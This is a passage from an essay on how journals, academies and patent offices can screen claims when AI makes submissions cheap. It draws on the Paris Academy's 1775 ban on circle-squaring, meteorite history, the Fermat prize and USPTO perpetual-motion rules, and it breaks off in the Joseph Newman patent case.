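Real screens can be much worse than the academy's. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents ran their own studies and founded a journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If an unflagged draft counts as passed, the referees had a sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 69%. Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but a screen with those rates would reject most sound claims and give the academy 6 sound claims a month, compared with 5 from picking at random.

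Ranking claims works better than passing or failing them. If the screen gives each claim a score, experts can check the 500 highest-scoring claims. Suppose the scores of sound and unsound claims follow two bell curves of the same width, just far enough apart that some cutoff would pass 80% of sound claims and reject 90% of unsound ones, as above. The top 500 then include about 66 sound claims when the academy receives 10,000 submissions and about 32 when it receives 100,000. The number falls by about half, whereas with pass-or-fail screening it falls from 37 to 4, so any institution that can rank its submissions should probably do so.

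*Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) analyses this arrangement of a quick, noisy screen followed by a few slow checks. Screening more candidates helps a great deal if a few score far above the rest, but if high scores thin out as quickly as in a bell curve, the benefit grows only logarithmically. The analysis assumes that extra candidates are as likely to be worthwhile as the earlier ones and that nobody is trying to fool the screen. Both assumptions are doubtful in a flood of AI-generated claims. If authors polish unsound claims until they score higher, the 32 falls too.

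The table compares these policies with making checks cheaper.

| How the academy spends 10,000 expert hours | Sound claims found among 10,000 | Sound claims found among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 checks, picked at random | 5 | 0.5 |
| 500 checks, picked at random from claims that pass | 37 | 4 |
| 500 checks, highest scores first | 66 | 32 |
| 5,000 checks of 2 hours each, from claims that pass | 80 | 40 |
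| A 6-minute check of every claim, if that settles it | 100 | 100 |

If a conclusive check is quick enough, institutions can run it on every claim instead of screening claims to choose which ones experts will examine. Even better screening always loses some sound claims. Quick, conclusive checks exist for some problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses the term "generator-verifier gap" for problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works.

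The institution can also make the claimant do most of the work. Suppose the academy requires a package that takes the claimant 20 hours to prepare and lets an expert finish the check in six minutes. The labour available then grows with the number of claims. For 100,000 claims, claimants would do two million hours of work that the academy could never have supplied. This works only if people cannot prepare an equally convincing package for a false claim.

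### How authors respond to overload

Careless checking probably attracts more submissions, an effect the example leaves out. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) models this with an elite journal that publishes a fixed number of papers and a mega-journal that takes the rest. Each author has one paper and a rough idea of its quality. Trying the elite journal has a downside, mostly delay, and authors try if the expected reward outweighs it. If the reward for publication is five times as large as the downside, everyone who thinks they have at least a one in five chance submits.

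When reviews become less accurate, weaker papers have a better chance, so more authors submit them. Editors then have to overwork their best reviewers or invite less qualified ones, which makes reviews even less accurate. Bergstrom and Gross expect this loop to make any initial increase in submissions larger and slower to fade, but not to continue until every author submits everything. Desk rejection helps a journal that has its own reviewers. Journals that share reviewers use it too little, because each gets the full benefit of the reviews it requests but uses up reviewers' time that the others also need.

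They probably understate the problem, because they leave out the most obvious effect of AI, that each author can write more papers. They also assume that authors judge their chances realistically. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a large computer science conference that accepted about 25% of its papers, in which the median author put the chance of acceptance at 70%. People who believe they have proved a famous conjecture may be even more confident.

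Overload also changes how authors spend their time. In the model by You and colleagues, an author divides effort between making a result true and making it look good, and looking good raises the paper's score only when nobody checks. Suppose that an hour of careful work adds at most 3 points to the score, and an hour of polishing adds 4 points if nobody checks. If reviewers check half of all papers, polishing adds an average of 2 points an hour, so authors do at least some careful work. If reviewers check 5%, polishing adds an average of 3.8 points an hour, and an author who cares only about the score does no careful work. Most researchers also care about being right, so they wouldn't abandon careful work entirely, but the incentive still favors polishing, and tools that make polishing more effective strengthen it.

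### Costly signals

When competent papers were hard to write, they were what economists call a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account. Employers cannot see directly how productive an applicant will be, but they can see the applicant's education. Kurlat and Scheuer describe education in Spence's basic model as "purely wasteful" because it teaches nothing useful. Employers can still learn from it, because less productive people find it harder to get. If education is worth the effort for productive applicants but not for the others, only productive applicants will get it.

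The same condition applies to anything an institution requires of claimants. Suppose a claimant would work up to 100 hours to get a claim accepted. A requirement that takes 40 hours to meet with a sound claim and 150 with an unsound one will sort the claims, because only people with sound claims will find it worth meeting. If AI tools reduce both times to 5 hours, everyone meets the requirement and the institution learns nothing from it. If the times fall to 10 and 120 hours, the requirement works as well as before, and people with sound claims save 30 hours. So an institution should ask how much AI has reduced the work of meeting a requirement with an unsound claim, rather than how much work the requirement appears to take.

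Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, show that a submission cost can deter weak papers even if it is the same for everyone. Suppose a good paper has a 50% chance at a top journal and a weak one has 10%. If publication is worth 100, a cost of 20 deters only the author of the weak paper. They conclude that long delays and fussy formatting rules can help by discouraging authors from sending weak work to high-ranking journals.

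That argument works only if authors know which kind of paper they have, and the people making implausible claims often don't. A sincere amateur with a wrong proof expects to succeed. Someone who submits an AI system's answer to a famous problem may have no opinion about whether it is correct. Fourie (2026) makes a related point about fees in *The Price of Submission*. Fees select the papers whose authors most value the attempt, and these are the best papers only if authors with better papers tend to value the attempt more. For implausible claims, then, an institution can rely only on requirements that are harder to meet when the claim is wrong, whatever the claimant believes.

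Signals that take little effort to produce can hurt honest people too. In an example in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), a professor writes recommendation letters, and a strong letter takes 4 units of effort. An employer hires two thirds of the students who bring one. When AI reduces the effort to 1 unit, the employer hires fewer students, and the professor ends up worse off despite the saved effort, because nobody can tell whether a strong letter took any effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) presents evidence that something similar happened in a real labour market, where job-specific written proposals signalled a worker's ability until language models disrupted that signal.

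Achim asks whether a perfectly rational editor could avoid the damage. In this model, the editor cannot see how good researchers are, but weaker ones find it harder to produce ambitious papers. The editor therefore uses ambition to decide how thoroughly to review a paper. As AI makes ambitious papers easier to produce, the editor has to demand more ambition to keep weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones, and ambitious papers take longer to review. Past a certain point, the amount of knowledge that reviewers verify stops rising and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could see researchers' quality directly, making research easier would do no harm. Achim assumes that AI does not make reviewing easier, so the result depends on reviewing not keeping pace with writing. Better checking tools are among the remedies Achim examines.

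### Three tests

A mechanism scales if it keeps the institution's work within its capacity as submissions grow, without more errors of either kind. The arithmetic and the economics above suggest three questions to ask about any mechanism:

1. Who bears the cost of checking?
2. Can someone meet the requirement without the claim being true?
3. What happens to the rare true claim?

If each additional submission takes any expert time, the mechanism will fail above some volume, which the institution can calculate from the minutes per submission. With 10,000 expert hours a month and six minutes per claim, the academy's limit is 100,000 claims a month. It also matters whether the mechanism reduces the total work or only moves it elsewhere. Fourie points out that authors send rejected papers to the next journal down, so turning a paper away reduces the total demand for reviewers only if the author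 gives up, tries fewer journals, or chooses one that asks for fewer reports.

Repeated attempts weaken a requirement just as they weaken a statistical test. If an unsound claim has an independent 10% chance of passing the academy's screen each time its author rewrites and resubmits it, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of passing at least once. Fourie finds in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* that when authors can run a screening tool themselves and some of them game it, the value of passing depends on how hard it is to get past the tool, rather than on what the tool detects. An institution that publishes its screen, or uses a commercial one, should assume that authors have already run their claims through it.

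Mechanisms that keep out junk with little effort often keep out true claims too. Refusing everything takes no expert time and lets no unsound claim through, but it also blocks every true one. Relying on reputation has the same fault to a lesser degree. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked, depending on how often its author has been right. Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct paper and loses 2 from using a wrong one. If a check uses attention worth 0.2, readers ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trust those who are right at least 90% of the time, and check everyone in between. If that attention is worth 0.5, they check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. As writing comes to take no effort, more papers compete for the same attention, the worth of the attention used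 by a check approaches two thirds, and readers check almost nothing. They believe authors who are right more than two thirds of the time and ignore everyone else.

An unknown person with a correct proof then cannot get it checked. Kuhle finds that this reverses only if the effort of checking falls faster than the effort of writing. An experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Kuhle cites, gives evidence that referees already use reputation in this way. In it, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 48% when it was anonymous, and 65% when it carried only the name of a junior co-author.

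Institutions rarely know how many true claims they turn away, because finding out would require checking the claims they refused. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on about 3,800 open problems in mathematics and computer science. The system flagged 485 results as promising, and they estimate that 214 of these, or about 44%, solved the problem. Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,300 or so, and they acknowledge that some may be correct, so nobody knows what share of the correct results the system flagged.

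Even a measured sensitivity can mislead, because it is an average and screens tend to reject sound claims more often when they are surprising. Suppose that 90 of the academy's 100 sound claims are unremarkable and 10 are surprising, and that the screen passes 88% of the unremarkable ones and 8% of the surprising ones. On average, 80 of the 100 sound claims pass, so the academy would report a sensitivity of 80% even though the screen rejects 92% of the surprising ones.

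## Refusing whole classes of claim

Every screen uses some expert time on every claim, so enough submissions will overwhelm it. An institution can avoid this with a categorical refusal, a rule that turns away every claim of a stated class without assessing its merits. Someone still has to recognise that a claim belongs to the class, but that usually takes seconds. The rule would turn away true claims as readily as false ones, so the institution needs some way of knowing whether the class contains any true claims.

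### The Paris Academy and the circle squarers

The best-known categorical refusal dates from 1775, when the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining attempts to square the circle. Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area with only a straightedge and compass. This ancient problem became a craze among amateurs in the eighteenth century. Jacob (2005) reports in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* that the Academy had received more than 300 memoirs on it since 1686, from roughly 150 people, including soldiers, priests, a doctor and a duke's valet.

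They wanted the Academy's approval, the best guarantee scientific work could have. To judge a memoir, the Academy normally named a commission of several members. One member wrote a report, the others signed it, and the secretary copied it into the minutes after it was read at a meeting. The report could recommend printing, encourage the author or reject the work. About half of all commissions never reported, according to Chabot, Passeron and colleagues (2022) in *Introduction générale des éditeurs*.

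A learned subject might have four or five commissioners, but an attempt to square the circle had two at most and, after 1745, usually one. Members disagreed about how much explanation they owed circle squarers. Some pointed out each mistake in the hope that the author would learn from it. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert tried this and gave up. Between 1742 and 1745 he helped report on ten successive memoirs by a monk named Ancelot, all containing the same error in slightly different forms. In 1746 he wrote on another author's memoir that it was worthless.

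Refuting a claimed squaring of the circle was often quick. A regular polygon drawn inside a circle has a shorter perimeter than the circle, and one drawn around it has a longer one, so polygons with many sides give close lower and upper limits for π. The academician François Nicole published tables of such polygons, which let a commissioner reject any value outside the limits without following the author's argument. When an author named Clerget claimed in 1751 that π was exactly 672416761/214036900, or about 3.14159269, Nicole used a polygon of 24,576 sides to show that it had to be less than 3.14159268.

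Clerget replied with 65 pages, blaming the rounding in Nicole's tables and complaining that Nicole was both judge and party to the dispute. Most of the work went into arguments like this one. Another academician, Jean-Sylvain Bailly, warned in 1769 that if circle-squarers could ask for new commissioners, every member would have to serve before the squarers were convinced. Academicians were also more patient with people of high status. Jacob's *De la quadrature du cercle au siècle des Lumières* describes how Robert Basselin, a retired professor of philosophy at the University of Paris, obtained two reports on the same book and "a great number" of meetings with the mathematician Alexis Clairaut, and still did not accept that the book was wrong.

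For more than ten years one willing astronomer, Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, wrote nearly all the reports on attempts to square the circle. In 1775 he took over the editing of an astronomical almanac and had much less time. That May the valet, La Frainaye, whose earlier memoir had received a severe report, sent in another. He defined the square root of a number as one eighth of it and concluded that π was 256/81, or about 3.16. The Academy voted to stop receiving or examining memoirs on squaring the circle. In its published statement, it extended the refusal to duplicating the cube (constructing a cube with twice the volume of a given one), trisecting an angle, and any machine claimed to achieve perpetual motion.

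### Did the Academy have good reasons?

The Academy gave four reasons. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had shown that no general rule could square every sector of a circle, and the Academy supposed that the same held for the whole circle. It had learned over more than seventy years that criticising people who tried to square the circle was useless. A rumour had spread that governments had promised large rewards for a solution, and only a public declaration could stop it. The obsession had ruined several families, so the Academy considered it a humane duty to discourage the pursuit.

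Jacob thinks the Academy exaggerated the harm, since barely ten of the 150 or so authors behaved unreasonably. But a rumour of a reward did circulate. About one squarer in ten asked for a reward, and several had confused the problem with the Academy's prize for better ways of finding longitude at sea. The Academy's mathematical reason was weak, because the lack of a general rule doesn't show that a particular case is impossible. Greek geometers had squared certain crescents, for example, though nobody can square every crescent.

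Experience was a weaker reason than it looks. If 300 attempts have all failed, the true success rate is probably below 1%, but the failures alone cannot show that it is zero. Most of these attempts also came from people who knew little geometry, so their failures were weak evidence of what a good mathematician might achieve. Jacob concludes that the decision actually rested on a near-consensus among mathematicians. According to the Academy's own volume for 1701, geometers would long since have declared the problem impossible if they had been willing to do so without an absolute demonstration. They were right, but Pierre Wantzel did not prove that duplication and trisection were impossible until 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann did not prove that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882.

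The Academy risked little by acting on a conviction, because a true solution would have been of little value to anyone but geometers. Mathematicians already knew π to more than a hundred digits, far more than any practical use required. The workload was small by modern standards, at 300 memoirs over 89 years, or fewer than four a year. The Academy mainly wanted to be rid of authors who would not accept an answer.

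Contemporaries objected that the Academy had a duty to examine such claims. Vausenville, an inventor whose squaring of the circle the Academy had rejected, called its decision an act of despotism and tried to sue for 150,000 livres. The journalist Simon Linguet, a former lawyer, wrote in 1779 that it was as if a synod had resolved to stop answering questions from the clergy of its diocese. He also suspected that the Academy was protecting prize money it did not want to pay out, but this was baseless, because the donor's will never mentioned the circle. His first complaint was better. The Academy accepted the authority of a court in scientific matters, and a court that refuses to hear a whole class of cases owes the public a reason other than its own fatigue.

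The refusal saved the academicians' time but did not stop the squarers, who were still writing in 1785. The Academy also still had to judge borderline cases. In 1777 it examined a memoir entitled *On the impossibility of squaring the circle*, probably because the title suggested a proof of impossibility, which no one yet had. The memoir turned out to be speculation about round, indivisible points.

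### Impossible by proof and impossible by physics

Institutions refuse whole classes of claim for four main reasons: the claims have been proved impossible, they seem to contradict well-tested physics, they concern a problem nobody has ever solved, or they were produced in a way the institution distrusts. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly in how sure an institution can be that it isn't rejecting a true claim.

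Proof gives the strongest grounds for refusing a whole class of claims. Each step with a straightedge and compass finds where lines and circles cross, which never requires more than solving a quadratic equation. Wantzel showed that no sequence of such steps can produce a root of a cubic equation with rational coefficients unless the cubic factors into simpler ones with rational coefficients. Doubling a cube of side 1 requires a length *x* with *x*³ = 2, and trisecting an angle of 60° requires the cosine of 20°, which satisfies 8*x*³ − 6*x* = 1. Neither cubic factors in this way, so both constructions are impossible. Lindemann showed that π is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so nobody can use these tools to construct a square with the same area as a given circle.

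Since then, institutions have been able to safely refuse these constructions unread, as long as they refuse only what has been proved impossible. Archimedes trisected angles with a ruler that had two marks on it. His method is correct and doesn't contradict Wantzel's theorem, which applies only to unmarked rulers, but a clerk told to return "all trisections" would return it. The Academy's 1775 rule was worded even more broadly. A clerk who applied it literally would have refused Lindemann's proof, which later justified the rule, because it was about squaring the circle.

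Impossibility is somewhat less certain in physics. An early encyclopaedia entry, *Perpetual Movement*, says only that there is "reason to think" such a motion impossible. The founders of thermodynamics did not prove the impossibility either. As Museo Galileo's *The end of perpetual motion?* explains, they assumed it and derived the limits of engines from it. The assumption is now well supported, because every engine built and measured since has stayed within those limits. A working perpetual-motion machine would contradict all those measurements, so institutions are very unlikely to lose anything by refusing such claims, though patent offices prefer to ask for a working model.

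Radium shows how such a refusal can go wrong. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported that it gave off enough heat every hour to melt its own weight of ice, with no visible fuel and no sign of stopping. That sounds like perpetual motion, and an editor applying a rule against "energy from nothing" might have refused the report. Yet the observation was consistent with conservation of energy, because the heat came from inside the atom, a source physicists had not known about. The rule should exclude claims that energy has no source, but not reports of heat whose source is unknown.

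### Stones that fell from the sky

Meteorites are the standard warning against calling something physically impossible. In September 1768, people at Lucé, in the French province of Maine, reported that a stone had fallen from a clear sky. Three such stones reached the Paris Academy from independent sources in 1769, and Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues examined one of them. According to *A Missed Connection*, they wrote that true physicists had always thought the existence of such stones very doubtful, and that the chemistry gave them no reason to change that opinion. Zittel (1901), in *History of Geology and Palæontology*, says that the commission called a fall from the heavens a physical impossibility.

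The commission did not refuse the claim categorically, because it analyzed the stone. According to Meteorite Times' *An September 1768 Witnessed Fall*, it found 36% iron, among other things, and concluded that the stone was a sandstone rich in pyrite, a common iron mineral. But nobody knew what a stone from the sky ought to contain, so no result could have been strong evidence for or against a fall. The resemblance between the three stones, which the Academy's own historian had noticed, was better evidence, because it would be unsurprising if all three had fallen but a coincidence if they were ordinary rocks from different places. The commission gave the resemblance little weight and relied on its prior.

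Zittel describes an official in Vienna who wanted such stones thrown out of the collections there, and notes that fortunately nobody followed the advice. Refusing a whole class of claim can lead an institution to discard the evidence that would show it was wrong.

Opinion on falling stones changed over about a decade. In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued that stones did fall from the sky, as popular belief held. In 1802 Edward Howard told the Royal Society in London that people had to accept falling stones as a fact, however inexplicable, according to *A History of Science*. The next year stones fell at L'Aigle in Normandy, and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to investigate. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* says that his report drew on hundreds of witness interviews and hundreds of stones, which he compared with the local rock. After the report, nearly everyone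 accepted that the stones came from beyond the Earth.

It was reasonable to demand strong evidence that stones fall from the sky. Even in 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Meteorite* said that the idea was too repugnant to ordinary conceptions to be accepted "upon slight or scanty evidence", and Biot's evidence was neither. The mistake was to treat an unexplained event as an impossible one. A perpetual-motion machine contradicts measurements, whereas a falling stone contradicted only the belief that there was nothing up there to fall. An editor can test any "contrary to physics" refusal by asking someone to name the measurements that would have to be wrong if the claim were true.

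### Famous unsolved problems

Nobody has proved that the famous open problems are unsolvable. An institution knows only that everyone so far has failed, and the Academy knew no more than that about squaring the circle in 1775. But a solution to a famous open problem is worth much more than a squared circle, and mathematicians at the University of Göttingen had to check submissions for one.

Paul Wolfskehl, a German mathematician who died in 1906, left 100,000 marks for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The Göttingen academy of sciences administered the prize and received 621 attempts in the first year, according to a letter printed in Paulo Ribenboim's *13 Lectures on Fermat's Last Theorem* (1979). At two hours each, checking them would have taken one person 31 working weeks. Edmund Landau,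 a professor at Göttingen, is said to have had students fill in printed forms that told the sender the page and line of the first mistake.

Landau's form was a sensible way to save labour, because a reader can reject a proof at its first fatal error without reading the rest. The prize rules saved more, because the academy would consider only published proofs and would wait at least two years after publication before paying, which left most of the checking to journals and their readers. Andrew Wiles collected the prize in 1997 for a proof published in 1995.

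The *Journal of the ACM*, a leading journal of theoretical computer science, limits how often an author can submit papers that claim to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, or a similar long-standing problem in complexity theory. No author may submit more than one such paper in any 24 months to the journal or to two related ACM journals, unless the editor-in-chief invites it. A corrected version of a rejected paper counts as a new submission. The journal says the rule exists because authors kept resubmitting papers after fixing only the errors that referees had found. People often mistake the rule for a ban, but the journal says it still welcomes work on these problems.

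This would have dealt with Ancelot's ten memoirs, and it would still let a stranger submit a correct proof. Nearly correct proofs are harder to handle. The proof Wiles announced in June 1993 had a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor had repaired by October 1994. Under the ACM's rule, he could not have resubmitted after those sixteen months without an invitation. An editor would surely have invited Wiles, but might not have invited an unknown author whose first version had failed.

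### Suspect kinds of paper

Some institutions refuse work because of how it was made, whatever it concludes. In October 2025 arXiv told computer scientists that it would consider review articles and position papers (which argue for an opinion) only after they had been "accepted at a journal or a conference and complete successful peer review", according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Authors must send proof, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that its other subject categories might adopt the same practice. arXiv presented the change as firmer enforcement of existing rules, since it had previously taken such papers only occasionally, when they were of academic interest and came from researchers it knew.

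The rule leaves journals to do the checking that arXiv no longer does. It probably loses few discoveries, because surveys and position papers seldom report any, but it can keep out useful work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, surveyed a young field and proposed research questions. It stayed a preprint and became one of the field's most cited papers. Under the 2025 rule, arXiv would probably have refused it. The team could have posted it elsewhere, as the Stanford Digital Repository now invites Stanford's computer scientists to do, but a paper in a university repository reaches far fewer readers.

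Journals face a similar problem with formulaic papers from open health datasets. NHANES, a US government survey that combines interviews with medical examinations, offers researchers thousands of variables, and software can test each one against any disease. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak and colleagues, 2025) counted papers that linked one variable to one disease. It found about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in the first ten months or so of 2024. When 28 of the findings about depression were corrected for the number of tests, only 13 remained statistically significant. In 2025 Frontiers, PLOS and other publishers tightened their rules on papers that only mine open datasets. Some journals refuse these papers unless they confirm the result on independent data.

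Refusing every NHANES paper would be a mistake. In the early 1980s the survey showed that Americans' average blood lead had fallen by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in petrol, and this helped persuade the government to cut lead in petrol further. The finding would have passed a rule requiring independent support, because separate data showed that the amount of lead in petrol had fallen in parallel. The useful part of these rules is therefore the demand for a second source of evidence, and a paper's use of a particular dataset is only a reason for editors to make that demand.

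### Refusing work because AI made it

The simplest response to a flood of AI-generated claims is to refuse them all, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so. Most such claims are wrong, and polished prose no longer helps an editor find the exceptions. There may be nobody who can answer a referee's questions. An author who spent ten minutes on a paper has little right to expect a volunteer to spend ten hours reviewing it, and it is somewhat unfair to let one person's software use up attention that others are waiting for.

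All of these are reasons to distrust careless submissions, but AI use is a poor guide to which submissions are careless. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Researchers had sought an algorithm as fast as theirs for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. A journal that refused AI-made work would have turned this paper away, even though they had checked the ideas and disclosed the AI's role.

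A ban on declared AI work punishes people for disclosing how they did it. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 AI-generated papers, of which 300 say so. If the people who disclose also tend to check their work, perhaps 30 of the 300 are right, compared with 7 of the other 700. The ban then removes 30 of the 37 correct papers and leaves 693 of the 963 wrong ones. The next year nobody declares anything. The editor has to rely on AI-text detectors, which make mistakes, and no longer has the disclosures that would have helped in judging those papers.

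A ban can still make sense for an institution whose purpose is to train or judge people, such as a student journal or a prize for young researchers. An institution that wants to know whether claims are true has much less reason to adopt one.

### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument for refusing a class of claims has five premises:

1. Experts' time is scarce, so time spent on this class comes out of other claims.
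2. The class contains no true claims, or so few that finding one takes more time than it is worth.
3. There is no quick way to tell a true claim in the class from a false one.
4. Whoever sorts the submissions can recognise the class reliably.
5. A true claim that the institution refuses will reach experts some other way.

Experts' time is scarce, so whether to refuse a whole class of claims depends mainly on how rare the true ones are. If a share *p* of the claims are true, each check takes *c* hours, and finding a true one is worth *V* expert hours, then examining the class is worthwhile when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. For squaring the circle, *p* is zero, so no value of *V* could justify the work. For a famous conjecture, suppose that a check takes 40 hours and a correct proof is worth 20,000. Examining the proofs is then worthwhile if more than one in 500 is correct. If only one in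 10,000 is correct, experts spend 400,000 hours on each success, and the journal should refuse them all. At one in 100, a success takes 4,000 hours, and refusing them is a serious waste.

These figures are invented, but they show how refusing a class of claim can be right for a century and then become wrong within a year or two. Refusal also makes the error hard to notice. The Academy could cite seventy years of experience because it had read the memoirs throughout that time. A journal that refuses a class unread learns nothing more about it, so its estimate of *p* stays the same even if the true value changes.

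Claims to have squared the circle are easy to recognise, because circle squarers usually announced what they had done, but classifying claims is harder in modern mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is equivalent to an elementary inequality about the divisors of whole numbers. Someone could submit a proof of the inequality without mentioning Riemann, and a clerk would let it through. Authors who know about the rule could do this deliberately, so it would mostly exclude those who are naive or honest.

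When one journal among hundreds refuses a class of claims, it is reasonable to hope that a true one will find another route, but not when every journal adopts the same rule. The academy of Lyon copied the Paris decision in 1783, and Jacob thinks the rest of Europe's academies followed it in practice. The shared rule did no harm in that case, because there were no true claims to miss.

A journal that had banned claimed solutions of famous problems at the start of 2026 would have refused the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May and, by July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. Mathematicians had offered many faulty proofs of it over the decades, so it was an obvious candidate for a ban. Yet the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026),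 in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify. Anyone can test a proposed counterexample by computing the determinant and then looking for two points that the map sends to the same place, so a shortage of specialists' time would have been no good reason to refuse the claim.

In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson reports that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came out the same month. In 2020, an editor would rightly have returned papers like these unread.

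The main mistake in these cases was to assume that no quick way exists to tell true claims from false ones. A ban sorts papers by subject, so it can't separate a sound proof from an unsound one on the same problem. A rule that rejected only claimed solutions without either a short calculation or a formal proof would have admitted the Jacobian counterexample and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP, and rejected nearly everything that Göttingen received in 1908. It would also have rejected Wiles's proof, which nobody in 1995 could have made checkable by computer.

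## Demanding a working model: the patent office

The Paris Academy refused to read claims of perpetual-motion machines, but the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) will consider one if the inventor supplies a machine for testing. Under this working-model requirement, a claimant must provide something others can test, as well as a description. A language model can describe a fuelless engine as convincingly as an engineer can, but the claimant must still produce one that runs. The office once asked nearly every inventor for a model, but now does so only for a very small class of claims.

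### When every inventor sent a model

The first American patent law, passed in 1790, required inventors to supply a model wherever the invention allowed one. Congress kept the requirement in 1836, when it set up a system of professional examiners. Inventors sent miniature ploughs, looms, locks and steam engines, usually no more than a foot in any direction. Examiners used them to see how the parts fitted together and to compare new inventions with old ones.

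Most of these models proved little about whether the invention worked. A miniature reaper can show how the blades connect to the wheels without cutting wheat. The law's wording still reflects this old purpose, since it allows the office to demand a model "of convenient size to exhibit advantageously the several parts" of an invention.

The patent office ran out of room for models. It issued fewer than 500 patents in 1840 and more than 12,000 in 1870, and nearly every one came with a model to store. Fires destroyed about 7,000 models in 1836 and about 87,000 in 1877. In 1870 Congress changed the law so that inventors had to send a model only if the commissioner asked for one, and in 1880 the office stopped routinely asking for them. In 1925 Congress voted to get rid of the remaining collection.

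Inventors built the models, but the office had to store them, so its burden grew with every application. The office learned little from them, because a good drawing shows just as well how parts fit together. Seeing a new hinge turn barely changes an examiner's mind, because almost nobody doubts that it will. An engine running without fuel would be far more informative, if the examiner could rule out a trick. It therefore made sense to drop the general rule and keep requiring models for claims that examiners have good reason to doubt.

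### How an examiner comes to doubt an invention

American law allows patents only for useful inventions, and a machine that cannot do what its inventor claims is not legally useful. Examiners judge usefulness using the USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* (2013), a chapter of their manual.

Patent examiners have to begin by presuming that the applicant is telling the truth about what the invention does. One credible use is enough, partial success counts, and an invention fails only if it is totally incapable of achieving a useful result. This amounts to a high prior, which is reasonable because most inventions people try to patent work at least a little.

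To reject an application on this ground, the examiner must show that a person with ordinary skill in the field would more likely than not doubt the claim. The examiner must support this with facts and reasoning, and where possible with documents such as journal articles. The office treats "incredible" as a conclusion to reach after looking at the evidence, so an examiner may not simply assert it. If the examiner cannot meet this standard, the applicant passes this part of the examination.

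If the examiner makes the case, the burden of proof shifts to the applicant, who has to convince a skilled person that the invention works. The applicant can reword the claims, argue, or send in evidence such as test data or a sworn statement from an expert. The examiner should tell the applicant what kind of evidence would settle the matter. The examiner then weighs everything again and decides on the balance of probabilities.

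The USPTO does not ordinarily require a physical model to show that a device works, "with the exception of cases involving perpetual motion". Inventors of other doubtful devices may choose how to prove that theirs work. According to IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011), a guide for applicants, the office requires a working prototype of a perpetual motion machine before it will examine the application, and will then test whether the machine puts out more energy than it takes in.

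In *Chilowsky* (1956), an appeals court held that the amount of evidence an inventor needs may depend on whether the invention conflicts with established science, but that "the degree of certainty as to the ultimate fact" should be the same for everyone. This is close to Bayes's rule, because the required posterior stays fixed and the likelihood ratio has to make up for a low prior. The balance of probabilities means odds of 1 to 1, so an invention with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

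Examiners also have to keep up with what people skilled in a field find believable. In 1963 a court approved the refusal of a supposed cancer remedy, partly because no cure for cancer was known. By 1995 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, did not consider treating cancer with chemicals an incredible aim. Examiners may no longer doubt a treatment merely because earlier ones failed. A journal that refuses every proof of a famous conjecture makes the same error of judging new work by earlier failures.

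### Joseph Newman's energy machine

The best-documented test of a perpetual-motion claim began in August 1980, when Joseph Newman, an inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, applied for a patent on a machine he later called an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". A battery pack drove a heavy magnet that turned in or beside an enormous coil of copper wire. Newman thought the machine released "gyroscopic particles" from the copper and so turned a little of its mass into energy.

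According to *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an examiner rejected Newman's application for a motor in August 1981 and again in January 1982, and the patent office's Board of Appeals agreed that November. The Board accepted that a competent engineer could build the motor from Newman's description. But it held that no motor could give out more energy than it took in, because the inventor could then feed some of the output back into the input and run the machine forever.

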